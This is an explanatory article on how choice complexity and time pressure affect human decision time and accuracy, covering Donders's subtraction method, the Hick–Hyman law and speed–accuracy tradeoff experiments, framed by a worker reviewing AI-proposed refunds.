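# Human decision speed under choice complexity and time pressure

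## How decision time and time pressure are measured

People take longer to decide when they have more options or harder ones, and they usually make more errors when rushed. Researchers have measured the first effect since the 1860s and the second since 1911. Both are relevant to a newer kind of work, in which people choose among, check or approve proposals from AI systems, often many of them and under time pressure.

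Suppose a worker at an online shop has ten seconds to accept or reject a refund proposed by an AI system. The screen shows the customer's message, an order history and two buttons. The worker accepts after seven seconds, which is an error because the shop had already refunded the customer. An observer could record the ten-second limit, the seven seconds used, the two options and the error, but none of these figures measures how long the worker spent deciding.

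### The parts of a response

Response time is the time from when a signal appears to when the person responds. In *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022) define it as the sum of the time to take in the signal, the time to reach a decision (decision time), and the time to carry out the movement. The first and last together typically take between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds in laboratory tasks, and researchers usually assume that they stay about the same from trial to trial for one person doing one task.

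That remainder matters a great deal when a response takes half a second, and much less when it takes seven. In longer judgments, it is also hard to separate sensing from deciding. The refund worker weighs the claim while reading for several seconds, so there is no clear boundary between the two, and a click log records only the total time.

Cattell (1886) explained in *The Time Taken Up by Cerebral Operations* that even in the simplest tasks, researchers cannot measure the time of the brain's operations directly, only the time between a stimulus and the movement that follows it. The Dutch physiologist Donders (1868) had already described an indirect method in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes"). He listed twelve steps between stimulus and response, from the sense organ to the muscle, and admitted that he could not time them individually. Instead, he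 added a mental step to a task and measured how much longer the response took.

In his first experiment, Donders fixed electrodes to both feet and gave a shock to one of them, and the person responded with the hand on the same side. When people knew which foot would get the shock, they made what psychologists now call a simple reaction, in which the signal and response are both known in advance. When they didn't know, they had to make a choice reaction, telling left from right and picking the matching hand. This added about a fifteenth of a second (67 milliseconds). Donders then asked five people to respond to a red light with the right hand and a white light with the left. The choice added 154 milliseconds on average, with 122 for the quickest person and 184 for Donders, who was twice the age of the others. He thought the choice added less time in the first experiment because people already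 tend, out of habit, to move the hand on the side of the shock, while the pairing of colours with hands is only a convention.

A third task let him divide the added time itself. One person called out a vowel and another, in the best series Donders himself, repeated it as fast as possible. He needed 201 milliseconds when he knew which vowel was coming and 284 when he did not. In the new version any vowel might come, but he answered only "i" and kept silent at the rest, so that he had to recognise the sound without choosing among responses. That took 237 milliseconds. Subtraction gives 36 milliseconds for recognising the vowel and a further 47 for selecting the response. (Donders also subtracted his shortest times, averaged the two sets of results, and settled on 39 and 36.)

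Subtracting one response time from another to time an extra step works only if adding that step leaves the others unchanged. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, call this the assumption of additivity and argue that brain researchers misapply it. Donders recognised the problem when he criticised an earlier attempt to time human nerves by touching the skin in two places. He remarked that someone who enters a room by two different doors, to do different things there, will hardly leave by a third door after the same interval. The same objection applies to his own subtractions. The broader idea that response time is a composite of several processes has lasted better, and the main theories still share it, according to *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* (2024).

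Some apparatus can separate movement time from the rest of the response. In one common arrangement, a person rests a finger on a home key in front of eight lamps and, when a lamp lights, lifts the finger and presses the button below that lamp. The task measures simple reaction time when one lamp is in use and choice reaction time when two, four or eight are. *The Effect of Chicken Extract on Mood, Cognition and Heart Rate Variability*, a nutrition experiment that used this arrangement, lists the time to lift the finger as "decision time", although it includes the time taken to see the lamp, so the label's meaning needs checking in each study. Separating out movement time matters because, as Myers and colleagues point out, two groups of patients may be equally slow for different reasons, one because its members are cautious and the other because illness has slowed their movements.

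Errors complicate all of these measures. Many of the people Donders tested found the third vowel task hard and called out when they should have kept silent. If someone did this even once, he discarded the whole series, because that person might not have waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials. More generally, people can respond faster by settling for less evidence, which means lowering their decision threshold, but they will then usually make more mistakes. This speed–accuracy tradeoff makes response times hard to interpret without error rates. Heitz (2014) points out in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that most behavioural studies ask people to be both fast and accurate. Each participant then chooses their own balance between the two, so average response times reflect both the difficulty of the task and the caution of the participants.

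### Uncertainty in bits

How long a choice takes depends partly on how many events are possible and how likely each one is. This uncertainty is measured in bits, a unit from communications engineering. Shannon (1948) used the logarithm of the number of possible messages as a measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, and each doubling of the options adds another bit, so eight equally likely options carry 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one, since each answer halves the remaining candidates. Shannon's example is a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each of which represents 5 bits.

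Options are seldom equally likely, and entropy extends the count to that case. Each option with probability p has an uncertainty of log₂(1/p) bits, which is large for rare options and small for common ones. Entropy is the average of these values, with each option weighted by its own probability:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

If four options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the common one has an uncertainty of 0.515 bits and contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or 0.360 bits, to the total. Each rare one has an uncertainty of 3.322 bits and contributes 0.332. The total, or entropy, is about 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely options. It is lower because a person who knows these odds can expect the most likely option seven times in ten. The Hick–Hyman law is the finding that reaction time in simple tasks rises linearly with entropy.

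Entropy is a poor measure of how much work a judgment takes. The decision to accept or reject a refund request has an entropy of at most one bit. If 19 in 20 requests should be accepted, the entropy drops to 0.29 bits, yet finding the one to reject may take ten minutes of reading.

### Complexity and pressure

Choice complexity, or what makes a choice harder, has more than one source, and the number of options is the easiest to count. When Donders had to repeat a spoken vowel, not knowing which one was coming added 56 milliseconds to his response time with two possible vowels and 83 milliseconds with five.

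Similarity between options can make a choice harder even when the number of options stays the same. Judging which of two lines is longer is easy if one is twice as long as the other and hard if they are almost equal. According to Myers and colleagues, when signals are hard to tell apart, evidence builds up more slowly and less reliably, and responses become slower and more variable.

Another source of complexity is the amount to check about each option, which is close to zero in the classic experiments but not in office work. Someone comparing three drafts of a forty-page contract has the same number of options as someone comparing three drafts of a paragraph, but much more to read. These sources of complexity also tend to occur together. A longer list of proposals usually contains more closely matched options and more text, so researchers who only lengthen the list cannot tell which of these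 changes slowed people down.

Sources of time pressure differ in how much freedom they leave the person. A deadline limits the time for each decision. For example, a refund claim might disappear from a worker's screen after ten seconds. A quota instead limits the total time for a set of decisions. At 360 refunds an hour, the worker still has an average of ten seconds for each, but can spend two seconds on an obvious claim and save the other eight for a doubtful one.

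Researchers can create time pressure by rewarding speed instead of setting a deadline. Heitz describes a 1966 scheme in which the psychologist Paul Fitts gave people one point for a quick right answer and took one away for a slow wrong answer. To encourage speed, he took away half a point for a slow right answer and only a tenth of a point for a quick wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped these two penalties. People shifted their balance between speed and errors even when nobody told them to.

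A backlog neither sets a time limit nor penalizes delay. A worker who sees two hundred customers waiting may or may not speed up. Heitz's catalogue of laboratory methods covers deadlines, payoffs and instructions to hurry, but not quotas or backlogs. The closest equivalent it lists is the pause between one response and the next signal. A shorter pause gives people more chances to score in the same session, so hurrying can raise their total score despite extra errors. People tend to speed up when the pause is shorter, though even the most responsive may need twenty trials to settle and some never change. A queue of real customers may not have the same effect, since the refund worker may gain nothing by clearing it.

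### Time taken and time allowed

A refund worker might be allowed ten seconds to make a decision and take seven. An employer or experimenter sets the time allowed, but the time taken depends on both the worker and the difficulty of the case. People take longer on hard cases and also get them wrong more often, so slow decisions can look worse in a set of records even where extra time helps.

In a hypothetical example, a shop has records of 200 refund decisions, half easy and half hard, and workers made each one in either four or eight seconds.

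| | Decided in 4 seconds | Decided in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy refunds | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard refunds | 5 of 10 right (50%) | 63 of 90 right (70%) |
| All refunds | 86 of 100 right (86%) | 73 of 100 right (73%) |

If the percentages in the first two rows show what four more seconds would do for any refund of that kind, the extra time raises accuracy by ten points on easy refunds and by twenty on hard ones. In the bottom row, the quick decisions are still thirteen points more accurate, because workers gave most of the extra time to the hard refunds. A manager who read only that row might limit everyone to four seconds, and on the same assumption, accuracy over all 200 refunds would fall from just under 80% to 70%.

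Sorting the cases by difficulty corrects the table, but real records seldom include a good measure of difficulty. The problem also remains when the task never changes. Heitz simulated an experiment with deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds and set accuracy to rise with the deadline, at 50%, 70% and 90% respectively. When he sorted the responses within each deadline by how long they had taken, the result depended on whether wrong answers tended to come later than right ones. Where they did, accuracy fell as response time rose.

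Real data contain both patterns. In visual search, according to Heitz, people mostly make fast errors and monkeys mostly make slow ones. He gives examples in which the two methods agree, but thinks they perhaps disagree more often. In 1911, the psychologist Henmon first demonstrated that the accuracy of a choice varies with the time it takes. He used the weaker method, asking people which of two lines was longer and sorting their answers by speed.

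To measure how much haste harms decisions, researchers need decision time to vary for reasons unrelated to the case or to the person's sense of how the decision is going. They can do this by randomly assigning people to different deadlines. Outside the laboratory, a staff shortage may work nearly as well if it cuts the time for every case that day without changing the mix of cases. A deadline longer than people need has little effect, and one that is too short makes them guess. If everyone gets the deadlines in the same order, the benefit of practice looks like an effect of time.

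Reaction-time experiments can establish how decision time grows with the number of options and varies with their likelihood, and experiments that force speed can establish how much accuracy people lose by hurrying. Both use tasks far simpler than deciding on a refund. Mathematical models link the two kinds of results but are only as good as their assumptions. Laboratory studies of complex judgments under time limits also test the causal effect of time pressure, using tasks closer to ordinary work. Field studies of experts can describe how people decide under pressure but seldom show what they would have gained from more time. Performance records cover large numbers of decisions with real stakes, but they show the effect of speed only where time varied independently of difficulty. The same limit applies to the evidence on AI proposals, advice and approval requests, which comes closest to the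 refund worker's position.

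## Reaction-time experiments and the Hick–Hyman law

Donders repeated a spoken vowel more slowly when it could be any of five than when it could be either of two. Two set sizes can't show the shape of the curve, which Merkel (1885) was the first to trace, in *Die zeitlichen Verhältnisse der Willensthätigkeit* ("The time relations of the activity of the will"). *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews this history for researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) and credits Merkel with showing that choice reaction time rises smoothly with the number of possible signals. Other psychologists attributed the rise to divided attention, or to a loss in the effective strength of each signal, but had no theory to predict its size. In 1934 Blank suggested that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, but didn't explain why.

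### Hick's lamps and keys

The British psychologist Hick (1952) offered an explanation in *On the Rate of Gain of Information*. He arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle, and a device lit one at random every five seconds. The participant had a Morse key for each finger, with each key assigned to a different lamp, and pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. A moving strip of paper recorded each light and key press.

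In the first experiment, Hick was the only participant. He practised for over 8,000 trials, then varied the number of lamps from two to ten, with every lamp equally likely to light, and discarded his wrong responses. His reaction time rose quickly over the first few lamps and more slowly after that, much as in Merkel's results. According to Liu and colleagues, Hick's main contribution was to interpret the curve. If a lamp is a message in Shannon's sense, then uncertainty about which message is coming slows the person down, and that uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the number of lamps.

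Hick found that log(n + 1) fitted his times better than log(n), where n is the number of lamps. The extra 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp has lit, which the formula treats as exactly as likely as each of the lamps lighting. This assumption is convenient, and it matters less as the number of lamps grows. With a single lamp, a person has no doubt about which key to press, so log(n) gives an uncertainty of zero. But they still have to detect that the lamp has come on, and log₂(1 + 1) gives one bit for that. In a second experiment, Hick and another practised participant made errors on purpose, and the same formula, adjusted for the information lost through errors, again fitted better.

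### Hyman's three ways of changing the uncertainty

Hick varied only the number of lamps, so he could not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the number of alternatives. The American psychologist Hyman separated the two in *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time* (1953) by varying the entropy in three ways. His participants responded to each light by saying a word they had learned for it, and each made more than 15,000 responses over three months.

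Hyman first varied the number of lights, as Hick had. He then kept the number fixed and made some lights more common than others. This lowers the entropy, so people should respond faster on average even though they have just as many responses to choose from. Finally, he changed the order in which the lights appeared. If one light always follows another, a person who has learned the rule has no uncertainty about the next light after seeing the first, although both lights may be as common as before.

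Reaction time rose with entropy in all three cases, and Hyman suggested that the relation was linear from 0 to 3 bits. His result is more informative than Hick's because it rules out any explanation based only on the number of options. Crossman (1953) plotted card-sorting times in the same way, and later experiments with simple tasks have generally produced similar results.

The resulting formula is the Hick–Hyman law:

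RT = a + b × H

RT is the average reaction time and H is the entropy of the signals in bits. The constant a is the time a response takes with no uncertainty, and the slope b is the time each bit adds. Researchers estimate both from the data. Hick's experiment with lamps and keys gave a slope of about 200 milliseconds per bit. The table applies that slope to equally likely options, first with Hyman's measure of uncertainty and then with Hick's.

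| Options | Entropy, log₂(n) | Time for uncertainty | Hick's measure, log₂(n + 1) | Time for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 ms | 1 bit | 200 ms |
| 2 | 1 bit | 200 ms | 1.58 bits | 317 ms |
| 4 | 2 bits | 400 ms | 2.32 bits | 464 ms |
| 8 | 3 bits | 600 ms | 3.17 bits | 634 ms |

If a is also 200 milliseconds, Hyman's version gives total reaction times of 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds for two, four and eight options. Each doubling adds 200 milliseconds, so each additional option adds less than the one before. Going from two options to three adds 117 milliseconds, and going from eight to nine adds only 34. If one of four lights came on in 70% of trials and the other three in 10% each (1.36 bits), the average reaction time would be about 130 milliseconds shorter than for four equally likely lights.

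### Does the slope measure a channel's capacity?

Shannon's theory describes communication channels, such as telegraph lines, that can carry only a certain number of bits per second. Hick thought of the person as such a channel, with lamp signals as input and key presses as output. If people extract information at a constant rate, a signal with twice the uncertainty takes twice as long to process. A slope of 200 milliseconds per bit would mean a capacity of five bits per second. If Hick's view is right, a person's capacity should carry over from lamps to other tasks.

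The psychologist Donald Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, rejects Hick's argument, which he says assumes that the person is a communication system and that this system is working at or near its maximum capacity. He accepts the first assumption as obviously true but argues that the second does not match the experiment, because people respond to one signal at a time. Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, quote his objection that this leaves "no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends".

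On one reading, Laming is referring to the source coding theorem, by which entropy sets the lower limit on how far a sender can compress messages. Suppose that one of two lamps lights on 19 trials out of 20. The entropy is 0.29 bits per trial, but a sender who reports each trial separately needs at least one binary digit (a 0 or a 1) per trial. The sender can approach an average of 0.29 digits per trial only by waiting for a long run of trials and giving short codes to the most common runs. Hick's participants could not wait, because they had to answer each lamp before the next one lit.

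Waiting would not have helped much, because people are poor at remembering a run of signals while new ones arrive. Laming cites Kirchner (1958), who had people respond either to the current signal or to an earlier one. Students scored 100% on the current signal, 92.9% on the signal two places back and 69.8% on the signal three places back. Older people scored only 51.9% at two places back.

Christie and colleagues agree that Hick's participants had no elaborate code, but show that the logarithmic relationship can arise without one. In their simulation, each possible signal makes one model neuron fire faster than its noisy background rate. An ideal observer counts the spikes and updates the probability of each signal until the remaining uncertainty falls to half a bit. With more possible signals, the observer starts with more uncertainty and needs more spikes to reach that threshold. Averaged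 over 2,000 simulated signals for each set size, the decision time rose with the logarithm of the number of possible signals.

In this simulation, the observer's uncertainty falls quickly at the start of each trial and then more slowly. The straight line appears only when the researchers compare average times across sets of different sizes, so even a perfectly straight line in human data is not evidence that people process a fixed number of bits per second. The researchers call the simulation a toy model, and they compared its patterns with human ones without fitting it closely to data. Usher, Olami and McClelland offer another explanation, deriving the same logarithm from a race between options in which people demand more evidence as the number of options grows. The law is therefore better supported as a description of reaction times than as a measurement of mental capacity.

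### How compatibility changes the slope

The slope varies too much between tasks to be a measure of fixed capacity. It ranges from about 200 milliseconds per bit to almost nothing, depending largely on stimulus–response compatibility, or how naturally a signal corresponds to its response. Hick's participants had to learn which key went with which lamp in an irregular circle. Leonard (1959) removed that step by having people rest their fingers on keys and press whichever one vibrated. The number of keys then made virtually no difference to their reaction times. Mowbray found the same when people read numerals aloud.

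Most tasks have slopes between those of Hick's lamps and Leonard's keys. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* (Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton, 2013) gives 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit as the usual slope when people press the button that lights up. At that rate, going from two options to eight adds 60 to 80 milliseconds, compared with 400 at Hick's slope. Donders's vowel results suggest an even shallower slope for repeating a sound one has just heard, which is a very natural response. He took 27 milliseconds longer with five possible vowels than with two, or about 20 milliseconds per bit.

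Earlier studies had found that the slope, b, was steeper when the signal and its response were in different places. Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues used a task of this kind to compare ten young adults with fourteen people whose average age was 78. Participants had to press the button opposite the one that lit up, with between one and sixteen possible buttons. The slope was steeper for the older group, so an estimate of b from students may not apply to other workers, even on the same equipment.

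Eye movements are the clearest exception to the law. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* that, in their earlier experiments, the number of possible targets had no effect on how soon people started to move their eyes. This held both for quick jumps (saccades) and for the smooth movements with which people follow a moving object. People were no faster even when they knew the required movement in advance. But the number of options did affect how soon they started when they had to look to the side opposite the target. The eyes and the targets were the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the rule linking the target to the eye movement.

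Berryhill and colleagues then retested the naming of digits. People named a digit equally fast whether it came from a small set or from one of up to eight, but they were faster when they knew which digit was coming. *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, by Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes, reports a similar result for pointing with a joystick. People reacted faster when there was only one possible target, but their times rose only slightly between two targets and eight. In both tasks, having to choose at all takes extra time but further options add little or nothing, a pattern that a single straight line through one, two, four and eight options would miss.

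### How practice changes the slope

Practice can reduce the effect of extra options on reaction time, much as a natural arrangement does. Knight and Dagnall (1967) found that two months of practice cut the slope from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. At those slopes, choosing among eight options instead of two would have taken 146 milliseconds longer before practice and 46 milliseconds longer after it. After six months of practice at a key-press task, a participant in one of Mowbray's experiments chose among up to ten options as fast as between two.

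In Seibel's experiment, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded almost as quickly when any of 1,023 signals might appear as when only 31 might. Each signal was a combination of lit lamps, drawn from ten lamps in the larger set and five in the smaller. The larger set carries five more bits, which would have added a second at Hick's slope.

It is less certain whether practice can remove the effect altogether. Welford questioned Mowbray's six-month result. Hyman's participants still slowed down with added uncertainty after 15,000 responses, and Hale found a sizeable effect after 5,000. The tasks differed in how natural their responses were, so we cannot predict how far the slope will fall from the number of trials alone.

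Too little practice also breaks the pattern. Christie and colleagues point out that in Hick's own data the logarithmic curve appeared only after practice. They argue that a beginner who knows there are ten lamps still responds as if many other things might happen, and that only experience narrows those expectations to the ten. The law therefore fits best in the middle of learning, when people have absorbed which signals to expect but do not yet respond automatically. Hick's 8,000 trials seem to have been enough to reach this stage but too few to go beyond it.

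### The range of the straight line

In Liu and colleagues' version of the law, reaction time in a simple task rises linearly with entropy between 1 and 4 bits (four bits correspond to sixteen equally likely options). They add that compatibility and training both flatten the slope, eventually almost to zero.

Beyond that range, the formula usually predicts times that are too long. Fitts and Posner observed in a 1967 textbook that reaction time seldom exceeds one second, however many signals are possible. With a slope of 200 milliseconds per bit and an intercept a of 200 milliseconds, the formula gives one second at 4 bits and 1.4 seconds at 6 bits, or 64 options. Fitts and two colleagues found in 1963 that people also respond to very rare signals faster than the law predicts. The upper limit depends on the task. Pollack found that when people had to name words, reaction time kept rising linearly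 to about 10 bits, or roughly a thousand words.

When people make many errors, their reaction times are longer than the law predicts for the information their responses transmit. The straight line therefore describes people who respond mostly correctly, and Hick obtained it in his first experiment partly by discarding incorrect responses.

### Repetition, frequency and recency

A signal is more likely to repeat immediately when there are fewer possible signals. With two equally likely lamps, the lamp is the same as on the previous trial half the time, compared with one time in eight for eight lamps. People respond faster to a repeated signal, so average reaction time would be shorter with fewer signals even if responses to non-repeated signals always took the same time. Each signal in a smaller set also comes up more often, and on average more recently, so people get more practice with it.

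Kornblum varied the frequency of repetitions independently of the number of signals, and found that reaction time rose with the number of signals only when immediate repetitions were common. This seriously challenges the Hick–Hyman law because it suggests that much of the classic curve could come from the mix of repeated and non-repeated signals.

van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, went further and controlled for frequency and recency as well. Twenty-four people responded to four signals in one half of the session and six in the other. The signals were colours in one half and shapes in the other, each with its own key. Two of the signals in each half, called probes, came up just as often and just as recently in the six-signal version as in the four-signal version. The other signals became rarer when there were six, as they would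 in an ordinary experiment.

People responded 190 milliseconds faster to a signal they had just seen than to one they had last seen two trials before. Because immediate repetitions are rarer with eight lamps than with two, a saving of that size would make the average reaction time about 70 milliseconds longer with eight lamps, even if the number of lamps had no other effect. The law gives a similar increase, 60 to 80 milliseconds, for the same change in a compatible task.

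Van 't Wout excluded immediate repetitions when measuring the effect of the number of signals. Responses to ordinary signals took 150 milliseconds longer with six signals than with four, while responses to the probes took 52 milliseconds longer. People made slightly more errors with six signals (5.9% against 5.0%), a difference small enough to be due to chance, so they were not simply slowing down to be more accurate.

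Of the two remaining influences, frequency was much stronger than recency. In the six-signal version, people responded 96 milliseconds faster to the probes than to the other signals, which appeared half as often. When immediate repetitions were excluded, each additional trial since a signal's last appearance added only 8 milliseconds to the reaction time on average, and this delay appeared only in the six-signal version.

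An effect of frequency counts against a law based on the number of options, but much less against one based on entropy. Hyman had made some lights rarer to separate the two, since a rarer signal carries more bits. In van 't Wout's experiment, each ordinary signal appeared on a quarter of the trials with four signals and an eighth with six, so it carried 2 bits in the first version and 3 in the second. Each probe appeared on a quarter of the trials in both versions and so carried 2 bits in each. If only a signal's own probability mattered, people should have responded to the probes equally fast in both versions. They were still 52 milliseconds slower with six signals, which suggests that the presence of other options itself slows people down. Van 't Wout proposes that people retrieve each response from memory and that the other learned pairs of signal and key interfere.

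But that remainder may not last. For the probes, the difference fell from 99 milliseconds in the first third of the trials to 27 in the last third. Without the first third, it averaged 28 milliseconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero with 24 participants. Van 't Wout thought the difference was levelling off and would not have disappeared. But each version had only 432 main trials, about a twentieth of Hick's practice, so we can't tell from this experiment what difference would be left after thousands. Repetition and frequency explain most of the effect of adding signals, and it is still unclear how much the number of options affects a well-practised person when both are equal.

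### What kind of choice the law describes

In all of these experiments, recognising the signal determines the correct response. When the third lamp lights, the person only has to find the third key, without judging which option is better. The law describes the time needed to get from a known signal to its response. Liu and colleagues doubt that the logarithmic relationship also holds for tasks that involve much real deciding.

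Response time grows differently when people handle options in other ways. Someone who reads a list from top to bottom before responding takes time in proportion to its length, so twelve items take four times as long as three. Someone who compares every option with every other makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3 for three options and 66 for twelve. Under the Hick–Hyman law, going from three options to twelve adds only 2 bits, or 400 milliseconds even at Hick's steep slope. Designers often cite the law as a reason to shorten menus, but people may spend most of their time on a long menu reading it.

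A logarithmic curve is not enough to identify the process that produced it. A person looking up a name in an alphabetical list can discard a large part of what remains at each step, so search time grows with the logarithm of the list's length. This would produce the same curve even if selecting the right response took no time.

The refund worker has at most one bit of uncertainty about which button to press. Even at 200 milliseconds per bit, resolving it would take at most 0.2 seconds of the seven seconds spent. The true figure is probably smaller, because the buttons are labelled and the worker presses them all day. Nearly all of the time goes on reading and judging the claim, which the Hick–Hyman law does not cover.

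## Experiments that force simple choices to be faster

Hick and Hyman measured how long people took when they were mostly right. Henmon's 1911 line-length experiment had instead compared the accuracy of fast and slow answers. According to *The Psychology of Confidence*, Henmon also concluded that the link between confidence and accuracy varied from person to person. Garrett replicated Henmon's main result in a 1922 dissertation and named it the "speed-accuracy relation". Pew's *The speed-accuracy operating characteristic* (1969) quotes Garrett's view that a judgment should "grow in accuracy with the increase in time taken to make it".

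Comparing fast answers with slow ones cannot show how hurrying affects accuracy, because difficulty affects both speed and accuracy. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) therefore uses "speed-accuracy trade-off" only for changes in speed and accuracy at a fixed level of difficulty. *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length* (Link and Tindall, 1971) shows why this distinction matters. Four students, each with at least 8,000 trials of practice, saw two lines in succession and decided whether they were the same length. The unequal lines differed by 1 to 4 millimetres. The students had to answer within 260 milliseconds in some sessions and within 460 in others. In the rest, they had no deadline and aimed only to be accurate. The table gives their accuracy, which would be 50% if they guessed, and the average time of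 their correct answers.

| Difference in length | 260 ms deadline | 460 ms deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 71% in 193 ms | 91% in 331 ms | 99% in 438 ms |
| 3 mm | 68% in 192 ms | 88% in 335 ms | 97% in 450 ms |
| 2 mm | 63% in 183 ms | 82% in 334 ms | 92% in 474 ms |
| 1 mm | 61% in 186 ms | 73% in 334 ms | 80% in 515 ms |

In the last column, the slowest answers are the least accurate, as in the hypothetical refund records, because the students took longest over the hardest pairs. Along each row, where the difficulty stays the same and the experimenters set the deadline, the students were more accurate when they had more time.

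All four students worked through the deadlines in the same order and finished with the sessions without deadlines, so practice may account for part of the gain. Link avoided this problem in a similar experiment by giving five people three deadlines in random order. They adjusted their speed and accuracy from one trial to the next, and the previous trial's deadline made no difference.

The deadlines also stopped people from slowing down for hard pairs. Under the 460-millisecond deadline, the students spent about a third of a second on every pair, so the extra difficulty appeared only in their errors.

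### Ways to make people hurry

The simplest method is to tell people to hurry. Howell and Kreidler (1963) gave people a task like Hick's and asked different groups to favour speed, accuracy or both, in what Heitz considers the first true experiment on the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Instructions have large effects, but people interpret "fast" differently and tend to drift back to their usual pace. Few people can maintain more than three distinct levels of haste.

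Payoffs such as Fitts's points are more precise, but the experimenter still has to decide what counts as slow. In *The elusive tradeoff* (1972), Swensson avoided this decision by charging people for every millisecond they took, at about $1.38 per second, and varying the reward for a correct answer. When the reward was small, almost all of a person's earnings depended on speed. People need time to learn what their errors and delays cost under any such scheme.

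Pachella, working with Pew and then with Fisher in the late 1960s, showed that a deadline is enough to make people choose faster, without payoffs. People get a tone or message when they miss the deadline, but they can still answer. Rinkenauer and colleagues later set target accuracies of 97.5%, 82% and 66% and adjusted the deadline in 30-millisecond steps until people reached them.

With instructions, payoffs and deadlines, people know in advance that they need to hurry and can lower their decision threshold. With a response signal, they must instead wait for a cue and answer as soon as it appears, without knowing when it will come. They therefore start every trial in the same way, and an early cue forces them to answer with whatever evidence they have. In a variant that Meyer and colleagues introduced in 1988, many trials have no cue, so people usually decide at their own pace and a cue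 only sometimes interrupts them.

Dambacher and Hübner (2013) tested the same people on the same task with both deadlines and response signals. Accuracy rose with time in much the same way with both, although people did somewhat worse with the signals. Heitz suggests that this is because watching for the signal takes extra effort and a known deadline lets people prepare. The close match suggests that accuracy depends mainly on how long people have had to take in the evidence, whatever makes them stop.

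### From chance to a plateau

At very short times, people do no better than chance. After a minimum time their accuracy rises steeply, and then it levels off. Researchers often describe this curve with an exponential formula:

A(t) = c + (m − c) × (1 − e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here, A(t) is accuracy at time t, c is chance, m is the plateau, t₀ is the time at which accuracy starts to rise, and r sets how quickly it rises. Suppose chance is 50%, the plateau is 90%, accuracy starts to rise at 250 milliseconds, and each further 100 milliseconds halves the gap between accuracy and the plateau. Accuracy would be 70% at 350 milliseconds, 80% at 450, 85% at 550 and 87.5% at 650. The first 100 milliseconds after accuracy starts to rise would add 20 percentage points, and the fourth would add only 2.5.

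Link and Tindall's results show the same diminishing returns. On the easiest pair, accuracy rose 19 points with the longer deadline, as people took 138 milliseconds more, and another 8 points with no deadline, as they took a further 107. On the hardest pair, accuracy rose 12 points with 148 milliseconds more, then 7 points with a further 181. Compared with no deadline, the short deadline lowered accuracy by 27 points on the easiest pair and about 20 on the hardest, where accuracy had less room to fall because people scored only 80% without a deadline.

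Pew replotted data from several experiments and found that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) rose in a roughly straight line with response time. Each tenfold improvement in the odds therefore takes about the same amount of extra time. If a person needs 100 milliseconds to go from even odds (50% correct) to 10 to 1 (91%), they need about another 100 to reach 100 to 1 (99%). Pew concluded that no single figure can express how much time a person saves by making one more error. Someone who is right 99% of the time can save a lot of time by accepting a few more errors, while someone who is right 60% of the time would save very little by doing the same.

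For long decisions, the exponential curve can level off well below 100% accuracy, whereas Pew's line has no upper limit. His data covered only the range where accuracy was still rising, so they can't show what happens beyond it. A plateau is more plausible when the evidence is poor, as when two lines are too similar to tell apart however long a person looks.

### What changes the curve

Two people may lose different amounts of accuracy under the same deadline. Heitz and Engle (2007) tested this by comparing people with high and low working memory capacity (the ability to keep information in mind while using it). Participants had to say whether the middle letter in a row was an H or an S, with deadlines ranging from 200 to 700 milliseconds. The row HHHHH is easy, but in HHSHH the surrounding letters suggest the wrong answer.

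On the misleading rows, both groups were close to chance at their fastest, and both appeared to reach the same accuracy when they had enough time. Between those extremes, accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group. A deadline in the middle of the range therefore reduces accuracy more for people with low capacity, while a very short or fairly long one affects both groups similarly. Researchers can't assign people a working memory capacity, so something else that differs between the groups could explain the result.

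In experiments that Heitz reviews, researchers gave people different doses of alcohol and had them judge sounds or images under deadlines or instructions to hurry. The more alcohol people had drunk, the less their accuracy improved with each extra moment they took.

Practice has the opposite effect. In nearly all of Pew's comparisons, accuracy began to rise earlier after practice and then rose more steeply. In Pachella and Pew's experiment, one group under pressure to be fast improved with practice almost entirely by making fewer errors, while a group with the same time limit but stronger incentives for accuracy improved almost entirely by getting faster. Pew also mentioned an experiment by Fitts in which accuracy rose more steeply when signals and responses were more compatible. Practice and compatibility therefore reduce both the time that each extra option adds and the time people need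 to reach a given accuracy.

### More options and less time

Hick had examined haste and the number of options together in his second experiment, in which he and another participant responded fast enough to make errors. In his view, hurried people save time by transmitting less information. If a proportion e of the answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other n − 1 keys, the information lost, in bits, is:

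e × log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1/(1 − e)) + e × log₂(n − 1)

With eight lamps, a 10% error rate loses 0.75 bits of information, which would shorten reaction time by 150 milliseconds at Hick's slope of 200 milliseconds per bit. With two lamps, the same error rate would save only 94 milliseconds. The formula also predicts smaller savings from each additional error. With eight lamps, the first 5% of errors would save 85 milliseconds and the next 5% would save 65. Real savings are likely to be smaller at high error rates, where reaction times are longer than the law predicts.

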